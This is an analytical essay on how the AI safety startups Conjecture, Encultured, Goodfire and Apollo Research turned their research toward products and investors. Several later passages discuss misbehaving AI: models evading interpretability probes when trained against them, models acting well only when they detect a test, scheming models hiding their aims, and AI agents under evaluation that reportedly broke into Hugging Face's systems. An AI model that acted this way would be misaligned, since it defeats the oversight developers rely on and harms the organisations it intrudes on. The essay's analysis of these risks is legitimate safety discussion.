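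Conjecture argued that businesses care more about reliability than raw ability. Leahy wrote that they want a system that follows instructions, not "a quirky brain in a jar with a personality disorder". On its website, Conjecture compares language models to engines and its own systems to airplanes. In this comparison, another company's model is a component, and a better model improves the product. Tactics fits this view well because its users can switch models.

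The answer is most convincing while strong models remain unreliable. Suppose a single prompt gets 80 invoices in 1,000 wrong, a chain gets 30 wrong, and each mistake costs £40. The chain saves £2,000 per 1,000 invoices. If better models cut both error rates by 90%, the chain saves only £200, and somebody still has to build and maintain it. A bank or hospital whose mistakes cost far more than £40 might still pay for the chain, but many businesses would not.

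Relying on other companies' models also weakens the safety argument. Each upgrade puts a network that is more capable but no easier to understand inside the visible steps. Conjecture could avoid this by using only weaker models, but then it would lose the commercial benefit of switching to stronger ones.

The other answer was political. Leahy and Alfour wrote that their roadmap assumed the world would choose not to build superintelligence, and referred readers to separate policy proposals for how that might happen. They added that good engineering would not solve misuse or negligence. If governments banned the most powerful systems, CoEm would face less competition from them and could offer many of AI's benefits at lower risk. Without a ban, a business that bought a CoEm would make its own operations safer, but the rest of the world would still be exposed to the systems other developers built.

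### Conjecture in 2025 and 2026

Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a summary of UK Companies House filings, listed the company as active in January 2026. Leahy had been its only director since Black left the board in December 2023. Conjecture had 21 employees in 2024, four fewer than the year before. Its cash fell by £4.8 million during 2024, to £2.86 million.

If no new investment arrived that year, Conjecture's net burn was about £400,000 a month, and its remaining cash would have lasted until about August 2025. The company was still filing accounts that October, so it had presumably cut spending, earned more or found other money. Endole gives no turnover figure, so it is impossible to tell how much the enterprise customers contributed.

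The accounts also suggest that the critics' estimate that Conjecture had raised about $10 million was too low. At the end of 2023 its liabilities were about £21.1 million, £12.2 million more than its assets. A year later its liabilities were only £376,000. Conjecture is unlikely to have repaid the difference, since its cash fell by less than £5 million. More probably, investors had supplied money under agreements that counted as debt until they converted into shares. The company filed shareholder resolutions and articles of association in January 2024, which is consistent with such a conversion.

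On that reading, investors had put in roughly £21 million, or about $27 million, by the end of 2023. Some of the liabilities may have been ordinary debts, and the critics could still have been right about 2022 if much of the money came later. But if Conjecture had received most of it by early 2023, it was under much less immediate pressure to earn revenue when it adopted CoEm than the $10 million figure suggests.

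In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had advised, which works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. His work changed from building the products in the roadmap to campaigning for the restrictions the roadmap depended on.

In June 2026, however, Conjecture's website still described a team building CoEm for customers, though its newest articles dated from December 2024. Neither the website nor Endole's summary shows how many businesses bought a CoEm system, whether any still use one, or whether the company has formally closed.

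## Whether money, failed research or conviction explains Conjecture's shift

Between April 2022 and February 2023, Conjecture replaced its original research agenda, and a year later it was selling the replacement, CoEm, to businesses. It may have changed because its investors wanted revenue and it had little money left. The original research may have produced too little to be worth continuing. Or the founders may have come to believe that building AI systems with firm limits, and taking political action against systems without them, mattered more than studying neural networks.

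| Explanation | What it predicts before the change | What it predicts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Low cash, and talks with investors about revenue | Research that customers will pay for, and little effort on anything else |
| Failed research | Internal reviews that report poor results | Other researchers also find the old topics unpromising |
| Conviction | Founders who voice doubts about the old approach while they can still afford it | Costly work that earns nothing and may even hurt sales |

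More than one of these explanations can be true. All three predict that Conjecture would give up its interpretability research, so the fact that it did isn't evidence for one over the others.

### The critics' case against venture money

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published on 12 June 2023, makes the fullest case for the financial explanation. Its two authors, a technical AI safety researcher and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community, stayed anonymous because they thought signing it would be professionally unwise. They warned readers not to assume they were unbiased. Their financial argument rests on five claims, only some of which outsiders can check.

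| Claim | Grounds the critics gave | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investors want impressive results and some control | How venture funding usually works | Yes |
| Many of Conjecture's backers had little interest in alignment | Information they could not disclose, and one investor's public statements | Only in part |
| A funding round with safety-minded investors largely failed, so Conjecture turned to venture capital | None stated | Only in part |
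| Profitable AI products tend to speed up AI development | Reasoning about competitors, and the examples of OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes |
| Conjecture described itself to venture investors as more interested in products than it told safety donors | Confidential sources | No |

The critics concluded that Conjecture's for-profit form would, by default, lead it to advance AI capabilities.

They named one investor, Nat Friedman, who had expressed scepticism about AI safety and strongly supported releasing AI models openly. They thought these views fit poorly with Conjecture's policy of secrecy. But Friedman was one of seven backers Conjecture named at launch, and his views are weak evidence of what the other six believed.

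The claim about the failed round matters most here because it describes money changing Conjecture's course. In April 2022, Conjecture planned to rely on venture money and products. According to the critics, it then tried to raise money from safety-minded investors "to become an alignment research organization". If so, the failed round returned Conjecture to its original plan by depriving it of funding that might have let it do without products.

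The critics worried that if Conjecture found a promising product, this could advance AI capabilities. A competitor could copy the product and build a better version on a stronger model. Conjecture would then have to train equally powerful models itself or buy access to its competitors' models, which would help fund them. Even a successful demonstration might draw more investment into the whole industry. The critics thought Conjecture would probably stop making progress on its products eventually and turn to building larger language models.

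There is no sign that Conjecture advanced AI capabilities. By December 2024 it was selling Tactics, which let customers switch between other companies' models, so it was buying from its competitors. A company with 21 employees can't have added much to their income, and the critics considered Conjecture far less of a risk in this respect than OpenAI or Anthropic. Their prediction about capabilities therefore looks too pessimistic. They could still be right that money changed the agenda, since research can follow the market without making AI more powerful.

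### What the investors knew

The critics said they had heard about the different pitches from several confidential sources, some of whom had spoken to the venture investors and others to Conjecture leaders who took part in the negotiations. An experienced AI safety researcher also recalled Leahy saying he would tell investors that Conjecture was very interested in making products, although its main focus was safety.

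If this is accurate, it complicates the financial explanation. It would mean that in 2022 the investors had changed what Leahy said about the research but not yet the research itself. Any pressure to change the research would have come later, when they asked to see the products.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research defended the investors in a comment, asking how the critics could know what the investors wanted or what Leahy had promised them. As he understood it, Conjecture had managed to choose investors who supported the mission of preventing catastrophe. He had not spoken to the investors either, but he had asked current and former staff. He later added that they gave him the impression that Leahy was very direct about his motives.

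Hobbhahn said he had no stake in defending Conjecture, and he had doubts about CoEm and the company's leadership style. But several of his colleagues at Apollo Research, including Lee Sharkey, had come from Conjecture. That gave him good access to former staff, and perhaps a reason to think well of their research.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, was not persuaded. He thought it extremely reasonable to assume by default that venture investors want profit. Hobbhahn's sources contradicted the critics', so somebody was probably wrong, but Shah saw no strong reason to believe it was the critics. After a further exchange, he called both positions reasonable.

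Testimony like Hobbhahn's should change the view of someone who starts from Shah's assumption, but not by much. Suppose four in five venture investors mainly want profit, and staff are twice as likely to say an investor is committed to the mission if that is true as if it is false. When staff say this about an investor, the chance that it mainly wants profit falls from 80% to 67%. The starting figure should perhaps be lower for Conjecture, because its best-known backers were investing their own money.

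Both accounts of the pitch could be true. The critics claimed that Leahy's pitch gave the impression of a company focused mainly on products, not that he had hidden his fears about AI, which he was discussing in public. An investor could know that the founders feared human extinction and still expect them to sell software. When the critics asked how close Hobbhahn's sources had been to the negotiations, he said he couldn't share that, so on this point both sides were relying on people they would not identify.

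Whether the first investors were sincere probably matters less than either side assumed, because Conjecture would still have to convince new investors in its next round unless the existing ones put in more money.

### Conjecture's reply to the critics

Conjecture's leaders called *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" in a reply published with it. They said most of its content came from their confidential discussions with the Future Fund and its regrantors in August 2022, and that much of that content was now out of date. The critics denied this, saying that more than 90% of the piece came from public information and their own impressions, and that they had heard about Leahy's pitches from other sources. They did remove one reference and some details of Conjecture's growth plans.

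Conjecture offered to publish the whole August conversation if the other participants agreed. Those messages would be better evidence of motive than anything in the critique or the reply, because they predate the change of agenda. They would still need careful reading, because Conjecture was writing to people who could recommend it for a grant.

In their reply, Conjecture's leaders agreed that the company's research output had been weak, but did not explain why it had changed its agenda or how it would balance profit and safety in future. They argued instead that the critics had misidentified the danger, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence by choice, not because the market and investors demanded it. They said anyone worried about a race should push for a ban.

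Seven months before the reply, Conjecture said it was concentrating on a single agenda because its funding was limited. This weakens the argument that, if founders' intentions matter that much, Conjecture's own agenda also reflected what its founders wanted. That argument is plausible for a company with plenty of cash and founders in full control.

The discussion changed a few positions. The critics had advised people not to work at Conjecture, but softened this to a general preference for most other AI safety organisations. Hobbhahn had thought such advice needed an extremely high standard of evidence, but he accepted Shah's argument that advising against an employer should need no more evidence than recommending one.

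### What the order of events supports

Conjecture had planned to sell products from the start, so the change that needs explaining is how its research and product work merged, not why it launched Verbalize. Throughout 2022 the company planned to keep the two separate, but by February 2024 Leahy was describing CoEm, its research agenda, as the AI that businesses wanted to buy.

Under the earlier plan, Conjecture could have sold any profitable software, and customers had no influence on the research. Once CoEm was for sale, customer complaints also gave the company a reason to change what its researchers did next.

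A shortage of money would explain this merger well, but the public record fits better with founders who chose CoEm for its promise as safety research and then found that they could also sell it. A company of about 20 people can hardly afford both an ambitious research programme and an unrelated software business, and investors might value a new way of building reliable AI much more highly than a transcription service. However, Conjecture introduced CoEm as a safety proposal in February 2023, and the public sales pitch came a year later. If the founders had invented CoEm mainly to attract customers, they would probably have mentioned customers sooner, although they may have done so in private.

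Conjecture's efforts to raise money from donors who cared about safety further complicate the financial explanation. The company spent a few months, a large part of its eight-month record, tailoring its research to alignment funders. It admitted that it had also wanted to avoid embarrassment, and that it had overestimated how much the extra polish would help it raise money. The effort seems to have failed even with the intended audience, because the critics found many of the posts hard to understand. Fundraising therefore helped to cause the poor results that Conjecture reported in November.

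The timing of Conjecture's shift is limited evidence of its cause, because the company's commercial and safety reasons for changing course were both getting stronger at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week after Conjecture's retrospective, and GPT-4 the following March. Conjecture announced CoEm between the two releases. ChatGPT made selling AI software more attractive by showing businesses what language models could do for them. It may also have convinced the founders that powerful AI would arrive before anyone understood neural networks well enough to make it safe.

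### Whether the original research had failed

Conjecture's founders were clearly disappointed with their first eight months. Hobbhahn thought outsiders should not judge the company's early output so harshly, because it was doing "hits-based" research, in which most projects fail and a rare success has to make up for them. If one two-week project in fifty produced a major result, a team that did only such projects for eight months would complete about 17 of them and have a 71% chance of getting no major result. If one in ten did, that chance would be 17%. How much one can conclude from the early failures therefore depends on the success rate one expected.

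The critics replied that about $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to spend on speculation, and asked Hobbhahn when he would start to expect results. He answered that it made more sense early on to judge a team's research process, and he thought Conjecture had reacted sensibly by switching to shorter projects.

Readers disagreed even about the company's most popular work. Some considered the simulators post a major conceptual advance. A commenter who called Leahy a friend thought its core ideas dated from about mid-2021, before Conjecture existed, and were still not technically rigorous after another year.

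Sparse autoencoders provide a better test, because other groups went on using them after Conjecture had moved on. They address the problem of neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A layer of 500 neurons may represent thousands of concepts, each as a pattern spread across many neurons. Researchers record the layer's activity as a list of 500 numbers, x. They then train a second network to translate that list into the activity of perhaps 4,000 units, f, and to rebuild the original list from those units as x̂. The training minimises

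‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises activity in the units, so that only a few are active at once, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. If the method works, each unit comes to represent one concept, so cats and cars that shared a neuron each get their own unit. A higher λ tends to make the units easier to interpret but loses more of the information in x.

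Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture published an interim report on the method in December 2022. They built artificial data from known features and showed that a sparse autoencoder could recover them. According to Hobbhahn, such work took about three people two weeks. The report came out three weeks after the company's gloomy retrospective, so Conjecture's interpretability research seems to have been improving shortly before CoEm replaced it.

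In 2023 a group that included Sharkey, and separately a team at Anthropic, applied the method to small language models and found that it could pick out understandable features. In May 2024 Anthropic reported extracting millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. When the researchers amplified a feature that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also trained large sparse autoencoders that year.

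In March 2025, however, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts than simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activity. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. By then Sharkey had begun working on an alternative that breaks down a network's weights instead of its activity. Investors still had faith in interpretability more broadly, and in 2025 Sharkey joined Goodfire.

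Conjecture's founders knew none of this in early 2023, but "failed research" poorly describes a cheap project whose method three of the largest AI developers were using within two years. The founders may still have been right to doubt that the method would make powerful AI safe. In its first eight months, Conjecture published a post on how a capable AI might get around interpretability methods even if the research went well. The post is useful evidence of motive because it predates the change, but it doesn't show that such doubts required a new agenda, since Sharkey, who wrote it, continued to work on interpretability.

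Later events are also some evidence against a purely commercial motive. Interpretability was the part of Conjecture's original research that customers were most likely to pay for, and Goodfire has since raised more than $200 million to work on it, several times what Conjecture appears to have raised in total. Founders who cared only about revenue might have kept the interpretability team and sold its tools. But in early 2023 that market barely existed, and a reliable assistant for office work was much easier to explain to a business.

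### Whether political campaigning shows conviction

Campaigning earns no revenue, so it should be a good test of what the founders believed. In November 2022 Conjecture explained why it had changed its mind about working on coordination among AI developers. It said other alignment groups had been more eager to cooperate than it expected, and alignment researchers had argued in good faith and been willing to change their views. It also said many people in machine learning had never heard a strong technical argument for alignment, so talking to them might help.

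By June 2023 the company's tone was much more hostile. In its reply to the critics, it accused the leading laboratories of choosing to build superintelligence, criticised effective altruists for supporting them, and called for a ban. The founders' political views had therefore changed considerably around the same time as their research.

Leahy had already signed an open letter in March 2023 asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That autumn he campaigned with ControlAI for governments to impose a pause. In November he attended the first international AI Safety Summit, in Britain, after warning that it might achieve very little.

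A founder interested only in profit could also have signed the March letter and given interviews about the danger of AI. Conjecture had promised not to build models beyond the state of the art, so a pause would have left its own plans intact while slowing the developers whose stronger models threatened CoEm's market. The interviews gave a small company free publicity.

The call for a ban on superintelligence was harder to justify commercially. An investor with shares in several AI companies could lose a great deal from such a ban, and Conjecture needed investors. Its products also came to depend on models from the kind of companies Leahy was attacking. If he spent two days a week on policy, that would have been only about 2% of a 20-person company's working time, but he was also the one who had to persuade investors and customers.

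The campaigning makes a purely financial explanation of Conjecture's behaviour unlikely, but it doesn't show that conviction led to CoEm, because Leahy could have demanded a ban while running an interpretability laboratory. Money probably explains why Conjecture narrowed its research to one agenda, and disappointment helps to explain why it was willing to give up its earlier ones. The founders' beliefs are the best available explanation for why it chose CoEm in particular, since they introduced it as a safety proposal and interpretability was at least as natural a product. Money is also important in explaining why CoEm later became a tool for businesses.

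Leahy's move to ControlAI in March 2026 is strong evidence that he believed in the political work, but much weaker evidence about what happened in early 2023, because his company may not have been viable by the time he moved.

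## Other alignment startups that changed course

Conjecture replaced its first research agenda with another, which it then tried to sell. Encultured AI switched from alignment testing to health care. Goodfire still studies what happens inside neural networks, but sells that research in the narrower forms that businesses and scientists want. Apollo Research kept its original research and added products.

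| | Encultured AI | Goodfire | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim at launch | Test alignment in a game world shared by people and AI | Understand advanced AI and reduce catastrophic risks | Test AI models for deception |
| Money raised | Not known | $207 million from investors, 2024–2026 | Grants from 2023, then a seed round of unannounced size |
| First product | A multiplayer online game (planned) | Ember, for inspecting and editing models | Watcher, for monitoring AI coding agents |
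| Work in 2026 | Health care | Tools for designing models, scientific discovery, basic research | Deception research, evaluations, governance, monitoring |
| Founders' reason for the change | Health care was a likely next step after gaming | Understanding a model should make it possible to control what it learns | A nonprofit could not easily meet the demand for evaluations |
| Strongest criticism | The new work may have little to do with alignment | Training with interpretability tools may teach models to evade them | Customers may pull staff away from research on severe risks |

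### Encultured AI's move from games to health care

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Nick Hay announced in 2022 that their company, Encultured, would make an online game for people and AI systems to play together. According to *What is Encultured's research agenda?*, an online explainer, an aligned AI should be able to play without ruining the fun or taking over the game world, even if it had the ability to. Critch worried most that several developers of equally powerful AI would race one another, each taking shortcuts on safety for fear that another would release first. A game full of people and AI systems with different aims would be a fairly cheap way to observe how such systems interact.

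But the company needed players as well as researchers. In *How will you compete in the market while optimizing for various things*, a comment on the announcement, a reader asked how Encultured could succeed if it optimised for anything besides what players wanted. An experiment might need an AI character to behave strangely for hours, and players who got bored could switch to another game. The discussion also raised a possible side effect on AI capabilities. A realistic game would encourage people to buy better graphics hardware, which would help fund the development of chips that AI companies also use.

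Two years later, another commenter noticed that Encultured had moved into health care and asked Critch why. The only explanation on record is second-hand, in a passage from Encultured copied out by a forum user called Sailor Sega Saturn. In it, the company described health care as "a likely next step for us after gaming" and said it had always wanted its research on human–AI interaction to be useful beyond entertainment. This explains why the founders might have thought the move consistent with their aims, but not why they dropped the game. The reason may have been financial, since hospitals have more to spend than the players of an experimental game, but the passage doesn't mention this.

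Critch's CV, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch*, groups Encultured with HealthcareAgents and theMultiplicity.ai as a single job he has held since 2021. In December 2024, LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)* still described the company's main strategy as a platform for alignment experiments, so outsiders' descriptions can stay out of date. Encultured comes closest of the three companies to leaving safety altogether. Its health-care work could still teach researchers how people and AI make decisions together, but only if the company published the results.

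### What Goodfire's customers can do

Goodfire meant to sell interpretability from the start. Its founders were Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, who had worked together at a recruiting startup, and Tom McGrath, who had founded DeepMind's interpretability team. According to Contrary Research, McGrath left Google in March 2024 to make interpretability "useful". When Goodfire announced its seed round that August, it promised tools for understanding, editing and debugging AI models, and said it aimed to mitigate catastrophic risks. Unlike Conjecture, whose first product was a transcription service that had little to do with its research, Goodfire was selling its research in a usable form.

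Its first platform, Ember, let developers see which concepts were active inside a model and strengthen or weaken them, much as Anthropic's researchers did with the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. If a shop's chatbot kept slipping into legal jargon, an engineer with a tool like Ember could look for the feature that becomes active when this happens and turn it down, instead of taking the usual approach of rewriting the chatbot's instructions or training it on new examples. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Ho, lists other uses, including explaining a model's decisions and removing ideological bias from models trained abroad.

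In 2026 Goodfire launched Silico, which gives customers an AI agent that plans and runs such experiments on their own models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* also describes a shared customer workspace for training and debugging. Silico costs businesses $1,000 a month per user, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Balsam. Research projects with Goodfire's own engineers can easily cost more than $1 million.

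*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's Series B announcement, lists four partners, three of which work in biology or medicine. One of them, Prima Mente, had built a model of epigenetic data, the chemical marks that affect how genes behave. Goodfire examined the model's internal workings and reported a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It called this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a large AI model. The same methods can reveal when a model gets the right answer for a bad reason, such as recognizing which clinic the samples came from.

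Goodfire's biological work is useful and may improve its general methods, but it covers only part of what safety researchers want from interpretability. They also want to study how language models might deceive their supervisors or hide their goals, and studying DNA models won't provide examples of this.

### The research that Goodfire gives away

Goodfire has also kept publishing research that no customer appears to have requested. In June 2026 it released work on detecting evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters for safety because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during the test.

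The most discussed example appeared that October. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) describes an essay by Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had worked on interpretability at OpenAI. Cammarata argued that neurons that seem to respond to several unrelated things are mostly less mysterious than they look. Conjecture's polytope paper had tried to get around the problem of such neurons. One well-known neuron in an image model responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata found that it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell, and concluded that it detects pointed objects.

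Cammarata then turned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, at OpenAI, he had interpreted 1.7% of them. He now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling margin of error is only about four percentage points, so the larger uncertainty is what counts as a main meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, thought the work solid and important but warned against directly comparing the 1.7% with Cammarata's estimate of about 90% for a newer model.

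Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had a more basic worry that people could understand part of what a neuron does and still miss something important. He said the neuron for pointed objects might also help represent a plan for taking over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks.

Any researcher can test and use the theory without paying Goodfire. Two years after the company's founding, its investors are therefore still funding some research it doesn't sell, although better methods should eventually improve its products too.

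### What the funding rounds rewarded

Goodfire's investors gave mostly commercial reasons for backing it. Lightspeed, which led the seed round, expected governments to require businesses to explain how their AI systems reach decisions. It saw a chance to turn interpretability into a product for people who aren't researchers. At the Series A in April 2025, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures said Goodfire would help businesses understand, guide and control their AI systems. Anthropic also invested, but its head, Dario Amodei, emphasised responsible development instead. By the Series B, Goodfire could point to well-known partners, the Alzheimer's finding and an experiment that halved a language model's false statements.

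Goodfire's stated goal changed over the same period. Around the end of 2024, its *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI* gave the company's mission as solving "the technical alignment problem for powerful AI systems". By March 2025 the stated goal was to understand and design superintelligent AI, and by May 2026 it was AI that engineers can understand, debug and shape as they do software. An engineering manager could more easily get approval to buy that than a solution to alignment. But Goodfire still called alignment nonnegotiable in its Series B announcement, so the new wording may be aimed at customers and not reflect a change in what the founders want.

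Goodfire's valuation puts more pressure on the company than the wording does. At the multiple assumed earlier, ten times yearly revenue, a $1.25 billion valuation requires sales of $125 million a year. To reach that, Goodfire would need more than 10,000 paying Silico users or about 125 research projects at $1 million each. For the Series B investors to make ten times their money, it would need yearly sales of $1.25 billion, or more than 100,000 users, before any dilution. That is a lot of users for a tool sold to people who train or adapt their own models, so Goodfire has a strong reason to look for something more valuable to sell than debugging.

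### Using interpretability to train models

In February 2026 Goodfire described a possible candidate. McGrath argues in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that developers train models largely by trial and error, without seeing what each example has taught the model. Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training to control what the model learns, which it calls intentional design. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* presented this as a new pillar of the company's research. Ho had already called for richer control over training in a July 2025 essay for Goodfire, before the company's Series B.

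McGrath's example is a text that does basic arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses the gradient, the signal that tells a network how to change in order to fit an example better. It compares the gradient with features found by a sparse autoencoder and gives each feature j a score:

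sⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ aⱼₜ (dⱼ · gₜ)

T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text. aⱼₜ is the activity of feature j at token t, dⱼ is the direction that represents the feature inside the model, and gₜ is the gradient at that token. The product dⱼ · gₜ measures how much dⱼ and gₜ point in the same direction.

Suppose the text has four tokens and the pirate feature has activities of 3, 0, 2 and 0. If the products dⱼ · gₜ are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the score is (1.2 + 0 + 0.4 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.4. A score far from zero suggests that training on the text would noticeably change how the model uses the feature. In McGrath's example, the affected features included arithmetic, pirate speech, an encouraging tone and a habit of starting sentences with "So".

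A developer could then try to keep the arithmetic and discard the rest. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because training on the text still rewards talking like a pirate, so the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this by not working against what the data teaches. He imagines a language model eventually reading the scores for every example and using written principles to decide what the model in training should learn from it.

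Critics fear that this kind of training will teach models to hide their faults. Suppose a model makes 100 false statements in every 1,000 answers, and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) flags 90 of them. After the developer trains the model to avoid being flagged, the probe flags only nine. From the probe alone, the developer can't tell whether the model is now making just ten false statements, of which the probe still catches 90%, or still making 100, most of which the probe misses.

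A person can identify a false statement by checking the facts, but nobody has an equally good way to check whether a model secretly intends to disobey. Many safety researchers therefore want to use interpretability tools only to inspect the finished model, and not during training, just as a teacher keeps exam questions out of lessons.

### Goodfire's answer and Nanda's defence

McGrath agrees that the simple version of this training fails. In Goodfire's experiment on false statements, the probe read a copy of the model that training did not change. The model being trained wrote an answer, the copy processed it, and the probe's reading of the copy determined the reward. The model could increase its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own internal activity, because the probe did not read that activity during training.

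According to McGrath, the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect false statements in the trained model. This is encouraging, but a model might learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy does not detect. The experiment also dealt with ordinary errors, and a model that identified the probe's purpose and acted to evade it would be a much harder test.

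McGrath also proposes to train with one set of interpretability tools and inspect with another. Tools used in training have to use little compute, because they run on every example. For a final inspection, developers could use AI agents that spend a long time studying one model. He admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade the others. He calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says developers would have to test them extensively before using them on a leading model.

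Nanda defended the research, though not Goodfire's business plan, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He has worked on such methods himself, so he is not neutral, but he knows their problems well. He points out that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers already train on what models write, and he sees no reason in principle why training on their internal activity must be worse. Internal activity might also reveal things that written answers can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being observed.

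Nanda thinks the danger depends heavily on the training method. If developers train against a fixed probe, researchers may still be able to build a new one afterwards. If developers instead retrain the probe every 100 steps, the model may become harder for any probe to read each time. A commenter doubted this, arguing that a model that had shifted its representations in a simple way might keep doing so, leaving new probes effective. Nanda replied that repeated retraining puts far more pressure on the model's readability.

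Nanda expects these methods to work best when they influence how a model generalises, by steering it towards one of two lessons that both fit the data. For example, a model trained on insecure code might learn only to write insecure code, or it might learn to be malicious in general. An intervention against the malicious lesson only has to make it harder to learn than the narrow one, because the model can still fit the data by learning the narrow one.

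He also questions what critics are trying to protect, since he doesn't yet trust any lie detector for AI models and considers the use of interpretability in developers' safety reports still experimental. But a method that is unreliable today may be needed in five years, and it may never become reliable if developers get used to training against it.

The critics' best reply is that a laboratory in a hurry will probably use a method that seems to stop a model from cheating on its tasks if nobody has proved that it also hides the cheating. One commenter called this an inverted burden of proof. Nanda answered that other researchers could easily look for hidden behaviour, and that he would probably assign someone to do it. That seems a good reason to allow the research, but not to rely on the method in a commercial product before the results are in.

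### Who would buy intentional design

The dispute would matter less if Goodfire never sold the method to the developers of the most powerful models, and Nanda thought such sales unlikely. Each developer would have to fit the method into its own training system and adjust it to its own model, which Goodfire could not do from outside. There are only about five possible customers, and he doubted that any would pay more than $25 million, since each could probably rediscover the method for less. Even if all five paid that much, Goodfire would receive a one-time total of $125 million. He thought companies that adapt freely available models were a better market.

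Another participant still didn't understand where Goodfire's investors expected profits to come from, if not from training leading models. Nanda suggested that profits might come from scientific discoveries, or that investors were simply willing to bet on an exciting field. Participants also disagreed about how difficult the changes to a laboratory's training system would be. Nanda called them a massive pain, while one commenter said they would take him a few days at most.

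McGrath told critics that the leading laboratories would make terrible customers, partly because they could easily cut Goodfire out, but he declined to rule out selling to them. He said that Goodfire might want to offer them tools for monitoring finished models, and that a training method that proved safe would be worthless unless somebody used it where it mattered. In his essay he wrote that Goodfire is not trying to build a superintelligence that improves itself, but that promise does not restrict what its customers do.

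Critics also complained that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. McGrath didn't discuss the details but said that the company's standard paperwork no longer includes such terms. Any silence from former employees about Goodfire's direction is therefore weak evidence that they agreed with it.

### Apollo Research's products and its research

Apollo Research started with donors and turned to investors almost three years later. According to Luthien, it began in May 2023 with money from Open Philanthropy and others. Legally, it belonged to a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money and administration for a project. In January 2026 the team moved into a new public benefit corporation, which paid the nonprofit for its intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. The payment meant that investors did not get the donor-funded work for free.

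Apollo Research gave growing demand as the main reason for the change. It said AI developers wanted more of its tests and research than a nonprofit could easily supply, and that safety work in general needed to grow a lot. It had said publicly in 2023 that it might become a company. That makes a sudden shortage of money a less likely explanation, though the reasons it gave in 2026 may still be incomplete.

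The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures, which had also backed Goodfire. Apollo did not say how much it raised, but said investors had offered more than it wanted to take. It could therefore choose among them, an advantage Conjecture seems to have lost after its first round.

Apollo plans to offer Watcher, its monitor for AI coding agents, first to companies at the forefront of building or using such agents. Later, it plans to adapt its tools for a broader market. Watcher is closely related to Apollo's research on scheming, though most businesses in that market will mainly want to prevent accidental damage.

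Apollo's published work has stayed on its original subject so far. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued that September that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo called for embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with the same access as a developer's employees, and it published principles for how they should work. Apollo would probably gain contracts if developers took this advice. But the argument also follows from its earlier research on models that hide their aims, since such models may be easier to catch during training.

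Donations still pay for part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research. This may be the most important difference from Conjecture, which failed to find donors for its research and had to turn to products. Donors can keep funding work on scheming that no customer wants, whatever happens to the monitoring business, but they can't stop good researchers from moving to the product team. Apollo lists many employees as "Member of Technical Staff", so outsiders can't tell how many work on research and how many on products. Apollo changed its legal form only in January, so any shift in staffing may take another year or two to affect what it publishes.

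### What customers wanted, and which companies are missing

Much of the difference between these companies may come from what they could sell at the start. Encultured's game offered players little that an ordinary game did not. Goodfire's tools were useful to businesses and scientists, though often for purposes other than safety. AI developers were already asking for Apollo's tests before it sold shares. Conjecture falls between Encultured and Goodfire because it eventually sold its own research, but only after replacing most of it.

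With so few companies, this could easily be a coincidence, and the available records probably understate how often safety startups abandon their missions. A company that raises $150 million publishes announcements and gives interviews, but one that runs out of money often lets its website lapse, and its founders may never explain what went wrong. Suppose four of ten safety companies abandon safety and then fail. If only one of those four leaves usable records, while all six of the others do, an observer will conclude that one company in seven abandoned safety, when the true figure is four in ten.

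Critics create a bias in the other direction, because they examine large or controversial companies most closely and have little reason to write about a small firm that has sold the same safety tool for three years.

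## Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence: selling products and refusing to

Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) are far richer than Conjecture or Apollo Research. Anthropic sells access to the AI models it studies, while SSI set out to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

### From research company to Claude

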